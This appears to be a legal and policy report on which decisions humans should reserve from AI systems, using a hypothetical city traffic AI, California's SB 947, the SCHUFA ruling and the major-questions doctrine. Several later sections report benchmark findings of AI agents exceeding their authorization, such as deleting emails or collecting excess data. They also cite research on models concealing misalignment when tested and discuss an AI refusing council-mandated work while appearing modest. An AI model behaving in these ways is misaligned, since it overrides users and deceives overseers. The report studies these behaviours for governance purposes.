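Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on September 30, 2026. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer "shall not rely solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a human corroborate the result, and may not use the result if the human can't corroborate it or finds it misleading. The employee must receive written notice that this happened.

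PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* describes a duty to support the system's result with other evidence, such as performance reviews. The enacted text is weaker because it also lets a reviewer corroborate the result with the same data the system used. If a faulty sensor recorded a warehouse worker as idle, the reviewer could confirm the dismissal from that faulty record.

Legislators reached this wording after Newsom vetoed a 2025 bill with the same name. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) quotes his complaint that the bill would burden businesses "using even the most innocuous tools". The earlier bill covered hiring, promotions, job assignments and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The new law leaves all of these out,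 so under this statute software may still reject every job applicant without a human check.

The law firm Fisher Phillips had warned that the 2025 bill gave no clear guidance on how relying "primarily" on a system differs from relying "solely" on it. The 2026 law keeps both words without defining them. However, once someone shows that an employer used a system to make the decision, the law helps the worker by requiring the employer to prove that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

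Even that clause contains a drafting error. It applies when a system has made a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", but "deactivation" is left over from earlier drafts that also covered app-based workers, and the legislators changed it to "termination" elsewhere. A judge would probably disregard the error, but an employer's lawyer could argue that the burden of proof does not shift in an ordinary dismissal.

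There is no evidence on compliance yet, because the law takes effect on July 1, 2027. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) says that workers can't sue under the law and must rely on the labor commissioner or a public prosecutor. A large company may well find a $500 penalty cheaper than a careful review. The law also covers cities as employers, so a California city could not let an AI dismiss a bus driver on its own.

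### When a score is the decision

A firm can avoid many of these rules by calling the machine's output a recommendation. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) addressed this tactic in a case about credit scores. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorizes, or to which the person has explicitly agreed. Even then, the person can usually demand human review.

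The CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency, arose after a woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in outline, citing trade secrets, and argued that it only supplied information and the lenders made the decisions.

The judges saw that this division of labor could leave her without an explanation, because SCHUFA had made no decision that it would have to explain and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. They held that the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the finding behind this, that too low a score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle,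 which applies even if the person never invokes it.

The judges therefore asked what happened to applicants with low scores, and paid less attention to who sent the refusal letter. This approach deals well with relabelling, but it brings back some of the vagueness that a list is meant to remove. The judges did not have to decide how strongly a bank must rely on a score for the rule to apply, because the German court had already described the banks' practice. A bank that refuses 95 of 100 low scorers appears to rely strongly on the score, but if 90 of those 95 also earned too little to repay the loan, the bank might have refused them anyway. To measure the score's effect, a regulator would have to compare applicants with similar incomes and different scores.

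Justice Kagan faced the same difficulty when challengers accused the FCC of rubber-stamping, and she declined to infer anything from a high approval rate. The *SCHUFA* judges were more willing to draw such an inference. They were also protecting an individual who could not see how the decision was made, which is a reason to put more of the burden on the firms.

The ruling makes a score supplier's duties depend on how its customers use the score, since the same number may be a decision at one bank and only information at another. This would be awkward for an AI vendor that sells the same traffic system to two hundred cities, because the vendor would have little idea how often each city overrules the system.

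Other judges have also examined whether a human who signed off on a decision had meaningfully reviewed it. Uber dismissed several drivers after its software flagged them for suspected fraud, and a Dutch court at first accepted the company's account that employees had reviewed the cases. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than symbolic. The drivers had to go through two rounds of litigation to get this ruling, which suggests that many violations of Article 22 go unchallenged.

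### Lists and standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, compares the two approaches. With a rule, lawmakers work out the content before people act, while with a standard they leave much of that work to whoever judges the act later. A rule takes more work to write and less to apply, so it is worth writing when the same situation comes up often. If a city spends 40 hours writing a rule on street closures and saves two hours of argument each time, it recovers the time after 20 closures.

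An AI makes many decisions of the same kind, which favors rules over standards. Engineers can also enforce a ban on a named action by withholding the tool it requires, and they can test the ban before the AI does any harm. They can't enforce a ban on doing anything "essential" this way. But the decisions a principal most needs to reserve are often rare or new. Kaplow's argument favors a standard for these, and a drafter can hardly list a power that no one has thought of using.

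Legislators can get the breadth wrong with either method, as another California bill shows. An early version of AB 1979 barred hospitals and clinics from using AI for "any activity requiring the use of professional judgment", according to the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026). The California Hospital Association objected that this would cover a wide range of useful technology. Under a later version, as summarized by CalMatters, an AI may not "independently perform" a clinical function that the law already reserves to a licensed professional.

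This is easier to apply, because hospitals can look up which functions require a license. It also gives them an incentive to argue that an AI did not act independently if a tired doctor signed its diagnosis. A *SCHUFA*-style clause would help by treating the AI's output as the decision whenever people adopt it without a real review.

A city could list the reserved decisions it can foresee and add a general standard for the rest. The list would settle ordinary cases quickly. The list should not imply that anything missing from it is allowed, or a clever agent could treat an omission as permission.

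### What a list would have caught

Copying section 35a would give a city odd results, because the section would stop the AI from closing a street for a weekend (B) but would not cover the face-recognition cameras (E). German lawyers treat a street closure and a speed limit as administrative acts, and both normally involve discretion, so an official would have to decide on the closure and the 30 km/h limit (C). Even a red light counts as an administrative act, which could raise doubts about retiming the signals (A). The daily charge (D) would need a by-law, and installing cameras is not an administrative act, although other German laws would restrict both.

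Suppose instead that the council had drawn up its own list a year before it saw any of the five measures. It would almost certainly have included taxes and charges, as the American procurement office did, and that would have covered D. Any councillor who had sat through a dispute about speed limits would probably have added citywide traffic rules, which would have covered C. Nobody would have thought to list A or B, so the AI could go ahead with both.

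Whether the list covered E would depend on when the council wrote it and how it was worded. Few councillors would have thought of face recognition in 2010, but many would in 2026. Even then, an entry that reserved "buying face-recognition cameras" would not cover a software update that added face recognition to existing traffic cameras. The council would do better to reserve "identifying people from images", whatever the equipment. It would also have to reserve the use of identifications that someone else supplies, or the AI could send the pictures to a contractor and receive a list of names.

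## Applying the tests to an AI's decisions

The council's list, however carefully worded, covers only decisions that somebody foresaw. For all other decisions, the AI needs a test it can apply before it acts, and few people have tried to build one from the legal doctrines.

### Five lessons from administrative law

The closest attempt is Caputo's 2025 paper. It is short and its subject is narrower than city traffic. It is about when the people who govern AI, in companies or government, should leave decisions about governing it to AI systems.

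He draws five lessons from administrative law. First, Congress and the courts have found ways to let agencies use their expertise while holding them to their purpose, so people who govern AI can hope to do the same, although they still lack the tools. Second, delegation should serve specific and limited purposes. Third, procedures can partly make up for a supervisor's ignorance, since a judge who can't assess the science behind a rule can still check that the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons. Fourth, public comment makes decisions better informed and more legitimate, so an AI that makes rules should have to consider and address people's comments. Fifth, relying on someone more expert is sometimes reasonable, because Congress could not do all the agencies' work without undermining itself as a representative legislature.

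Building on the lesson about limited purposes, Caputo cites the intelligible-principle test and the major-questions doctrine and suggests that people might mark some areas as non-delegable. His examples are critical risk thresholds (the points at which an AI system counts as dangerous enough to need special measures) and the military use of autonomous AI. Because human lives depend on both, people might have to design the rules for them, or at least closely instruct and oversee an AI that does. He doesn't derive these examples from the signs that judges look for, so readers can't use his reasoning to identify others.

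He then sketches three applications:

- **Risk thresholds.** An AI could research and propose the threshold at which a developer must fully evaluate a system's dangers, if people give it clear guidance. An accountable human might still have to accept or reject the proposal.
- **Red-teaming**, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. An AI could decide where to send the testers, provided it explains its choices and a human signs off on "huge shifts".
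- **Computing power.** Companies already use software to decide how much of it each user's request receives. If access becomes essential to ordinary life, they may need procedural rules like those that agencies follow when they hand out essential benefits.

Caputo includes risk thresholds both among the areas that might be reserved for humans and among the tasks an AI might take on. These are consistent if the AI does the research and a human sets the threshold. The phrase "huge shifts" is harder to apply because it raises the same difficulty as "major" and Caputo doesn't define it. He leaves writing decision rules to further work.

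A later survey, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), covers research on building AI systems that follow legal rules, borrow the structure of legal institutions, or use lawyers' methods of interpretation. Those methods include canons, which are standing rules for reading a text. Robe classes the major-questions doctrine as a canon, so an AI could in principle apply it to its own instructions. But American judges recognise a major question largely by comparing it with earlier cases, and according to the survey, AI systems can't yet reliably make the value judgments needed for that kind of reasoning.

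### Other proposals for reserving decisions

Some proposals list the decisions reserved for humans. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) defines a "Non-Delegable Core" of government decisions that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences or need moral judgment in context. Under this proposal, no algorithm may make these decisions, however capable it becomes, and an accountable human must be present when they are made. The category of coercive power is very wide and, taken literally, would require a city to have a person at every junction with a traffic light, because a red light is coercive.

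*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) is about companies that use AI agents to develop more AI. It singles out "authorization", meaning the approval of a decision whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if it were wrong, such as starting a costly training run, releasing a model, or weakening the oversight of AI agents. As of November 2026 humans still made these decisions, although Anthropic reported that its model Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. The paper proposes that companies report how far they have handed over such decisions, not that they be forbidden to do so. These reports would at least let legislators see whether they need a stricter rule.

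Users make a similar distinction between doing the work and holding the authority. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants judged separately how much work an AI should do and who should keep authority over consequential decisions. The study recommends letting people hand over a task and choose where the AI must stop for approval.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a working system that combines a list with a standard. Developers label each type of action in advance as always, never or possibly irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the software asks the user first. Scrolling down a page is never irreversible, so the agent does it without asking. A second language model judges only the possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, and decides whether each one needs approval.

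### Four questions

The procedure below is one attempt at the decision rules Caputo asked for. It was built from the doctrines for this report, and nobody has tested it.

1. Is the decision on the principal's list of reserved decisions?
2. Does it touch a fundamental right, or a power that only the principal may use?
3. Does it show the signs of a major question?
4. If so, has the principal clearly authorized it?

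The AI returns the decision to the council, with its research and a recommendation, if the answer to question 1 or 2 is yes, or if the question is major and the council hasn't clearly authorized the measure. Otherwise it may decide, as long as the measure falls within an ordinary reading of the mandate. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) repeats an example in which someone tells an AI to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and it buys a plane ticket to Japan. That AI has misread its instructions, which is clear without applying the major-questions test.

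The second question comes from German and EU law. The AI asks it before the question about authorization because German courts require more than clear wording when a measure seriously restricts rights. To keep the question answerable, the AI asks whether the measure would identify individuals or operate without their knowledge. Asking whether it restricts people who have done nothing to prompt it would be closer to the German cases, but that would also cover ordinary rules such as speed limits.

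Questions 3 and 4 follow the American doctrine. Leske (2026), a critic of the doctrine, explains that a court first asks whether an agency claims a power of great economic or political significance, *or* one that would transform its authority. That "or" would be nearly unworkable for an AI, because retiming every signal affects every driver and would count as major on size alone. The procedure therefore requires a measure to be both large and new, as were all six measures the Supreme Court rejected. The other signs, such as public controversy, help the AI explain the problem to the council but don't decide the question.

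The council also has to define "large", which the Supreme Court has never done. Suppose it chooses 4 million a year, a tenth of the traffic budget, and counts residents' money and time as well as the city's own spending. A measure is "new" if no previous manager of the city's traffic, human or machine, had settled that kind of issue. None of the questions covers whether a measure can be undone, so a council worried about irreversible decisions should add such decisions to the list.

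### The five measures

Suppose the AI still has its original eight-word mandate, and the council's list reserves only taxes and charges. The AI would stop at the first answer that reserves a decision, but the table gives the answer to every question to show where the tests give different results.

| Decision | Size | 1. On the list? | 2. Right, or council's own power? | 3. Large and new? | 4. Clearly authorized? | Who decides |
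|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: retime 300 signals | Affects every driver | No | No | Large, but not new | Not needed | AI |
| B: close one street for a weekend | One street, two days | No | No | Neither | Not needed | AI |
| C: 30 km/h across the city | 500,000 residents; cheap signs | No | No | Both | No | Council |
| D: daily charge | 60 million a year | Yes | Disputed | Both | No | Council |
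| E: face-recognition cameras | 1 million | No | Yes: identifies people | Not large | Not needed | Council |

Decision D would bring in one and a half times the whole annual budget, or an average of 120 per resident. It also resembles a tax, and whether the power to impose it is reserved for the council depends on whose law the city copies. American law lets a legislature delegate the setting of a tax if it gives enough guidance, so the AI would go on to question 3. In Germany the charge would need a by-law, so the AI would stop at question 2. The result is the same under both readings while charges are on the list. But if the council removed them and adopted the clause that allows a charge of up to 4 a day, the AI could impose the charge under the American reading but not under the German one.

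Decision C adds little to the city's spending, but in the earlier example the lower limit caused delay worth 15 million, or three hours a year for each resident. If the AI counted only public spending, it would rank the cameras above a rule that slows down everyone in the city. It could also evade the threshold by lowering the limit on one street at a time. Spread over 1,000 streets, the same delay comes to only 15,000 per street. The procedure therefore needs to add up the effects of all decisions of the same kind over a year.

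Only the question about rights stops decision E. The cameras would record many people, but when American judges cited the number of people affected, those people had homes, jobs or money at stake.

The example is convenient because its short list leaves each test something to catch. The fuller list considered earlier would stop C, D and E at the first question. The other questions are worth asking only for measures that nobody thought to list.

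### Judging before the event

Unlike a court, the city's AI would have to answer the four questions from its own forecasts. If it predicted that the daily charge would raise 3 million instead of 60 million, it would classify the charge as small and discover the mistake only after drivers had paid.

The law of agency can tolerate some vagueness because a human agent has something to lose. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent authorized to spend $100 on a courier. The agent can choose the firm, but an agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50 personally. An AI has no money and no fear of a lawsuit, so somebody else bears the loss. Riedl and Desai mention a real shopping AI that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs.

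Plans also change as the AI carries them out. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that an agent's authority is not fixed, because principal and agent keep interpreting it as they deal with each other. By June, a signal plan that the AI correctly classified as routine in March might include lower speed limits on half the city's streets. The AI would have to repeat the four questions whenever the plan changes.

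### When nearly everything is new

Merrill includes novelty in his rough statement of the doctrine, but much of what a new AI does is novel in some sense. Comparing the AI with the city's human engineers helps only where the engineers could have done the same thing.

Question 3 should cover only new powers, so it helps to separate them from new methods. Adjusting traffic signals every few seconds uses an old power in a new way, while charging drivers is a new power even if a clerk collects the money by hand. New methods still matter for question 2, as they did in the German case about police data.

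This distinction doesn't settle every case. An engineer who watches a junction for an hour learns how many cars pass, while an AI that watches every junction all year learns where particular cars go. Someone could describe the AI's monitoring as either a better traffic count or a new power to follow people, and if the AI may choose the description, it can also choose the result of the test.

### One model in many cities

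Government agencies rarely make the same decision 200 times, but an AI model sold to 200 cities may. Suppose it retimes signals in a way that adds 20,000 hours a year to drivers' travel time in each city. At $10 an hour, that is $200,000, far below the $4 million threshold, so every city's AI correctly classifies the change as minor. Across all 200 cities, drivers lose 4 million hours a year, worth $40 million, and no council has considered the total. *Governing Well* calls for continuous monitoring that can catch "what no single decision reveals". No city could do that alone, because each monitors only its own streets.

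Errors spread in the same way. Suppose a reader has a one-in-twenty chance of wrongly concluding that "pricing" permits a daily charge. If 200 officials each read the word independently, about ten cities would impose an unauthorized charge. If one model gives the same answer in all 200 cities, there is a 95 percent chance that none does so and a five percent chance that all do. The average is the same, but the second pattern can produce a national policy that nobody chose. The vendor could, however, correct all 200 systems with one update.

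In the published version of *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that conventional monitoring and enforcement will work for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at "unprecedented speed and scale". *AI Agents are not ready* adds that the law of agency assumes one principal and one agent, whereas trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI does. The company that trained the city's AI therefore has some influence over what it treats as large or new, even if the council wrote every word of the mandate.

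### Do current models recognise the limits?

Applying these tests depends on whether an AI notices that it has reached a question it may not settle. Researchers have begun to measure a similar ability, mostly with everyday computer tasks. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 scenarios in which a model could act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. They include 48 matched pairs meant to differ in only one feature. In one pair, the first scenario moves a file to the trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days, and the second deletes it permanently. Ten models each judged every scenario five times.

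Whether the user had asked for the action affected the models' decisions most. When the instruction no longer covered the action, they chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often. They chose to act 17 to 63 points less often when the action was made irreversible, and 0 to 65 points less often when the stakes were raised. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the human annotators more often than any other model, but it didn't change how often it acted in any of the 12 pairs about stakes. These results are encouraging for question 4 and less so for question 3. The figures for stakes and irreversibility are rough, because 13 of the 24 pairs behind them also changed something else.

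The models were less cautious when they had to do the work themselves. Pochampally gave them 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and a way to ask the user. Every model asked less often than when it had judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 4.2 percent of cases, down from 47.5 percent. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) had earlier found a similar gap. Models passed more than 98 percent of questions about whether actions were dangerous, but fewer than 26 percent of the tests in which they had to avoid such actions. A city that asks its AI whether the mandate permits a charge should therefore also test the AI in a simulation where it can impose one.

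Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested only behavior. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions, and an agent could complete every task without overstepping. In one example, a user asks which emails she could delete, and the agent deletes some of them. They tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, and the agents overstepped in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs.

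Agents overstepped about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1 percent) as at low effort (19.3 percent). Across 91 matched pairs, they overstepped in 17.9 percent of runs overall when the forbidden action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy and in 20.8 percent when it would not, a difference that could easily be chance. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for those that did not. This association held after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, framework, effort and subject area, but it doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because the tasks that prompt a question may differ from the others.

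Explicit rules help, at least when a model gives up nothing by following them. When Pochampally gave three of the models written policies, they decided correctly 97 to 100 percent of the time, and all six errors were unnecessary questions. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), removing a statement of what the user had authorized raised the rate of overstepping by 12 to 17 percentage points. Both findings support putting a list first.

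Agents do worse when a rule stands between them and their goal. *ScopeBench* (2026) set agents 30 computer-security tasks that they could complete only by going outside the stated limits. Depending on the model, agents did so in an estimated 13 to 66 percent of runs. *ScopeBench* presents these rates as an upper bound, because real tasks usually offer a permitted route. But *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offered both a permitted route and a tempting shortcut in each of its 648 test cases. Across 13 models and 25,207 runs, the more capable models overstepped more, and the most capable did so at rates of 43 to 61 percent.

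Much of that overstepping consisted of collecting too much data early in the task. An AI that applies the four questions only to its final measure would miss this. For example, the traffic system might gather the location records of every phone in the centre just to plan some signal timings, and then correctly classify the timings as routine.

Permission can mislead an AI as well. *The Memory Trap* (2026) had agents do minor coding jobs, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, while a user told them to stop asking for confirmation. The agents wrote themselves notes about this instruction. The researchers then supplied such notes in 300 simulated scenarios with higher stakes, which a model judge rated at a median of 9 out of 10, compared with 2 for the original jobs. They concluded that agents overgeneralize from harmless exchanges. A commissioner who approves fifty street closures without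 scrutiny could likewise lead her AI to stop asking about more serious decisions.

Even an express instruction may be a mistake. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instruction was to make an archive copy of one file and then permanently delete everything in a documents folder, and Gemini 3 Flash deleted it all. In another, a $5 million transfer failed only for lack of funds. Both instructions would pass question 4 because they were clearly worded. An AI should probably confirm a clear instruction that makes little sense in context, although it could also misjudge which instructions those are.

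These evaluations mostly concern an individual's files, messages, purchases or code. They don't test whether a model would recognize that a speed limit affects a whole city, or that a council has already rejected a similar charge. The city would have to write its own matched pairs, such as two camera orders that are identical except that one includes face recognition.

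## Choosing who enforces the limit

The four questions leave the AI to judge its own authority. A city could accept that, or it could have an official, an outside auditor or a court check the AI's answers. American judges have faced the same choice with government agencies. In *Whitman* (2001), the Supreme Court decided whether an agency can fix a defective statute by limiting its own power.

### Restraint as a cure

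In 1997 the EPA tightened its air quality standards for ozone and fine particles. The D.C. Circuit thought the agency had no principle for deciding how much harm was too much. Instead of striking down the relevant part of the Clean Air Act, the judges sent the standards back and told the EPA to find a narrower reading of the Act that supplied such a principle. They argued that an agency bound by definite standards of its own is less likely to act arbitrarily, and that courts can check its decisions against those standards. They conceded that this would not serve another purpose of the nondelegation doctrine, having Congress make the important choices.

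The Supreme Court rejected the idea, then found an adequate standard in the Act itself. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that if Congress has given away legislative power without a standard, an agency that chooses which part of that power to use is making the choice Congress left out, and that choice is itself an exercise of the forbidden power.

Suppose the city told its AI to "improve the city", and the AI announced that it would only retime traffic signals. Residents would be safer, but the AI would have chosen the scope of its own authority, and it could choose a broader one next month.

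Kenneth Culp Davis, a scholar of administrative law, had put more faith in self-restraint. In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), he argued that legislatures will never write precise standards for everything officials do, so officials should confine their own discretion by publishing rules as early as they can. In *Disciplining Delegation After Whitman v. American Trucking Ass'ns*, Bressman recommends that courts use ordinary administrative law to keep demanding such rules after Scalia's opinion. She relies on Justice Louis Brandeis's advice in a 1936 case that judges should not decide constitutional questions unless they must. A judge could then reject a standard because the agency never explained where it drew the line, without deciding whether Congress had delegated too much. In *Beyond Accountability*, she adds that the choice between constitutional and administrative law does not affect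 legitimacy, as long as agencies supply the standards.

Davis and Bressman want an agency's rules to improve how a grant of power is used, no matter who made the grant or how loose it is. Scalia's opinion leaves room for this, because he denied only that such rules can make an invalid grant valid.

Published rules also give outsiders something to enforce. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the Attorney General had issued a regulation letting an immigration board use its own judgment. The Supreme Court held that he could not dictate the board's decision in an individual case unless he first repealed the regulation.

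### Agencies that find they have too much power

In February 2025 President Trump ordered government agencies to review their existing rules and identify, within 60 days, several kinds that he considered unlawful, including rules on matters of "social, political, or economic significance" that lacked clear statutory authority. The Supreme Court's formula refers to *vast* significance. Because the order omitted that word, agencies had to apply a stricter test to their own rules than judges do.

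The EPA has since applied the major-questions doctrine to its own climate rules. The Clean Air Act requires it to regulate a pollutant from new vehicles after an "endangerment finding". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), the EPA must find both that the pollutant may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare and that the vehicles' emissions contribute to it. The EPA made this finding for greenhouse gases in 2009 and began setting vehicle standards the next year. According to the EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the agency reviewed the finding because of a separate order the President signed on his first day in office. On February 12, 2026, it withdrew the finding and every standard based on it, for vehicles from cars to heavy trucks.

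*Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026) sets out the EPA's reasoning. The agency now reads the Act as covering only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. It adds that even if the text could support a wider reading, the major-questions doctrine would forbid it, because Congress has not clearly given the EPA power over greenhouse gases. It also argues that regulating vehicles is futile because their effect on the climate is too small. The EPA's original proposal also disputed the science, but the agency dropped that argument.

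The EPA also says it needs a "limiting construction" to avoid a conflict with the nondelegation doctrine, since under its old reading it might have had to regulate even water vapor. This resembles what the D.C. Circuit asked for in 1999. *Whitman* does not rule it out, though, because the EPA presents the limit as one Congress wrote, not one the agency chose.

The main obstacle is *Massachusetts v. EPA*. In 2003 the EPA refused to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles, relying partly on the tobacco case, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled against it. The majority had "little trouble" fitting greenhouse gases into the Clean Air Act's definition of an air pollutant. It distinguished the tobacco case because regulating emissions would not lead to extreme measures and because the EPA could not identify any conflicting act of Congress. It also thought Congress had deliberately used broad language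 so that the Act would not become obsolete.

The EPA replies that the 2007 decision concerned only a general definition and that later cases have changed the law. Kranz and colleagues answer that the Court never withdrew the authority it recognised in 2007, and that Congress has since built on it. *Hot Take on the Endangerment Repeal* makes a narrower objection, that it seems more logical to apply the doctrine to particular regulations than to the finding behind them. Past practice also counts against the EPA. Regulating greenhouse gases from vehicles may have been new in 2010, but the agency went on to do it for sixteen years.

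Even so, the EPA may win. Georgetown Law's *From Massachusetts to Major Questions* notes that none of the five justices in the 2007 majority is still on the Court, while three of the four dissenters are.

The case has moved slowly. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026) reports that the first challengers sued on February 18, and that in April the D.C. Circuit set deadlines for preliminary motions but none for the main arguments. The repeal had taken effect two days before that order. On October 5 a panel denied a request from a group of young plaintiffs to suspend the repeal (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*). The EPA's judgment about its own power has therefore governed the car industry for months without any court having reviewed it.

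We usually trust people more when they rule against themselves, because they seem to be giving up something they want. That reason doesn't apply to the EPA's leaders, who wanted the climate rules gone, though their motive doesn't make their legal argument wrong. A later Administrator could have restored the standards with a good explanation if the EPA had repealed them only as a matter of policy, but if the courts agree that the EPA never had the power, only Congress can grant it. Davis wanted officials to publish rules for using their power, which they could later improve, whereas the EPA has denied having the power at all.

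An AI could also use a limit this way. The council's second draft orders it to lower the speed limit on any street with three serious injuries in two years. If the AI refused because it considered speed limits a major question, it would be overriding the council while appearing modest. The city therefore needs a way to challenge an AI's refusals as well as its measures.

### Rules that developers write

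The city's AI will arrive with some limits already built in. Anthropic and OpenAI both train their models using long published documents about how the models should behave. In the constitution for Claude that it released in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to stay within what people have asked and authorized it to do, and to avoid high-stakes actions that those people have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. Anthropic also says that the best time to pause for human confirmation is usually just before a potentially destructive step. It writes that it wants to avoid, for now, giving AI systems high-stakes power that nobody could later take back, which limits Anthropic and the rest of society as much as it limits Claude.

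The late-2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rely more on an agreed scope for each task. A model working on its own should stay within that scope, which sets the smaller goals it may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. It should not collect money, data or access for their own sake. OpenAI also ranks instructions, so a business using the model can change some default behavior but not the highest-ranked rules.

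Both documents would help the city, because an AI that followed either of them would probably ask before it started charging drivers. But neither company knows which decisions this council considers its own, and general caution doesn't fill gaps in the mandate. Scalia's point applies fairly well here, because the council still hasn't said what it wants, even if a careful model can make eight vague words less dangerous.

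The companies can also rewrite their documents whenever they like. Kolt and colleagues observe that developers usually write these policies themselves, and often choose the principles opaquely, with too little public input or scrutiny. The city could treat a new version like any other material change to the model and repeat its tests before accepting it.

Nothing quite like *Accardi* requires a developer to follow its published rules. If Claude acted outside its authorization, a resident could not sue simply because Claude had violated Anthropic's constitution. The resident would need another claim, such as that the city broke privacy law. California's 2025 statute on frontier AI comes closer, since it requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. But it covers catastrophic risks, not traffic, and only the state's attorney general can seek penalties.

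### Evidence that models overstep

OpenAI also found the overstepping that Zhang, Li and colleagues measured in tests, in one of its own most advanced systems. In September 2026, the company dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. People enforced the limit here, rather than the model itself, but they worked for the company that would have sold the model. A different company might have read the same results and released it anyway.

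### Four outside checks

A city that doesn't want to rely on the AI or its developer to enforce the limit has several options. They differ in who can start a review, who has the burden of proof, and whether the review happens before or after drivers are affected.

| Check | Who can start it | Who must prove what | Before the measure takes effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Nobody has to complain | Whoever wants the AI to have a tool must justify it | Yes |
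| Approval by a named body | The AI must apply | The AI must show that its mandate covers the measure | Yes, unless silence counts as consent |
| Outside auditor | The city, or a law that requires audits | The auditor must find the breach | Partly: tests before use, records afterwards |
| Court | Usually someone the measure harms | The challenger must show harm; in a major-questions case the government must show clear authorization | Rarely, unless a judge suspends the measure |

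Permissions are the simplest way to enforce the limit. If engineers connect the AI to the signal controllers but not to the billing system, it can't collect a daily charge, however it interprets "pricing". But a permission gives access to a tool, and one tool can serve several purposes. An AI that may read the traffic cameras to count cars could also use the pictures to track a particular car. The city also has to decide who may change the permissions, and that should be neither the AI nor anyone whose work depends on getting the AI's measures adopted.

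A named body can judge purposes, and it puts the burden on whoever claims the power, as the major-questions doctrine does. The choice of body matters. If the mayor judges the traffic commissioner by average journey times, the commissioner wants much the same things as the AI and may approve too readily. The city's data protection officer would be a better judge of the cameras. Residents also need a way to bring complaints to this body, or it will hear only the AI's account.

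Auditors suit a system that makes too many decisions for anyone to approve one by one. Under ordinary procedure, Caputo notes, the EPA recently took three years to change one number in its standard for fine particles, handling 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page preamble. An AI that issues orders every day could not work that way. He proposes "deference to audit", under which judges would check that a government agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, and would defer to the agency on that basis. One evaluation of a system could support many of its decisions, so the work of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

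A random audit is more likely to catch common errors than rare ones. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 orders a month and 20 of them exceed its mandate. An auditor who examines 50 orders at random has about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20. If only one order exceeds the mandate, but that order installs face recognition across the city, the sample has a 5 percent chance of including it. The auditor should therefore read every order of a dangerous kind and sample the rest.

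Testing the AI in advance has a different weakness. Kolt and colleagues cite research in which AI systems recognised that they were being tested for safety and some concealed their misalignment. An auditor who sees only the tests may pass a system that acts differently on real streets, so the city should also give the auditor its working records.

Courts are the most independent of the four and usually the slowest. They also depend on someone bringing a case. Drivers who receive a bill know that the charge exists and can show what it cost them. People whose faces the cameras recorded may never find out, and an American judge could turn them away if they can't show that the system identified them. The complainants in the German police data case did not need such proof.

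A driver would sue the city rather than the AI, because an AI is not a legal person. That rightly holds the city responsible, but a judge's order can affect the AI only through officials who know how to carry it out. If those officials had given the system no way to stop a measure partway through, winning in court would do the driver little good.

### Whoever enforces the limit gains power

Each of these checks gives someone power over what the AI may do, much as the major-questions doctrine, in Justice Kagan's view, gives judges power over policy. Leske (2026) argues in *More Major Questions Hypocrisy* that the doctrine transfers legislative power to the courts, although it is supposed to keep that power in Congress.

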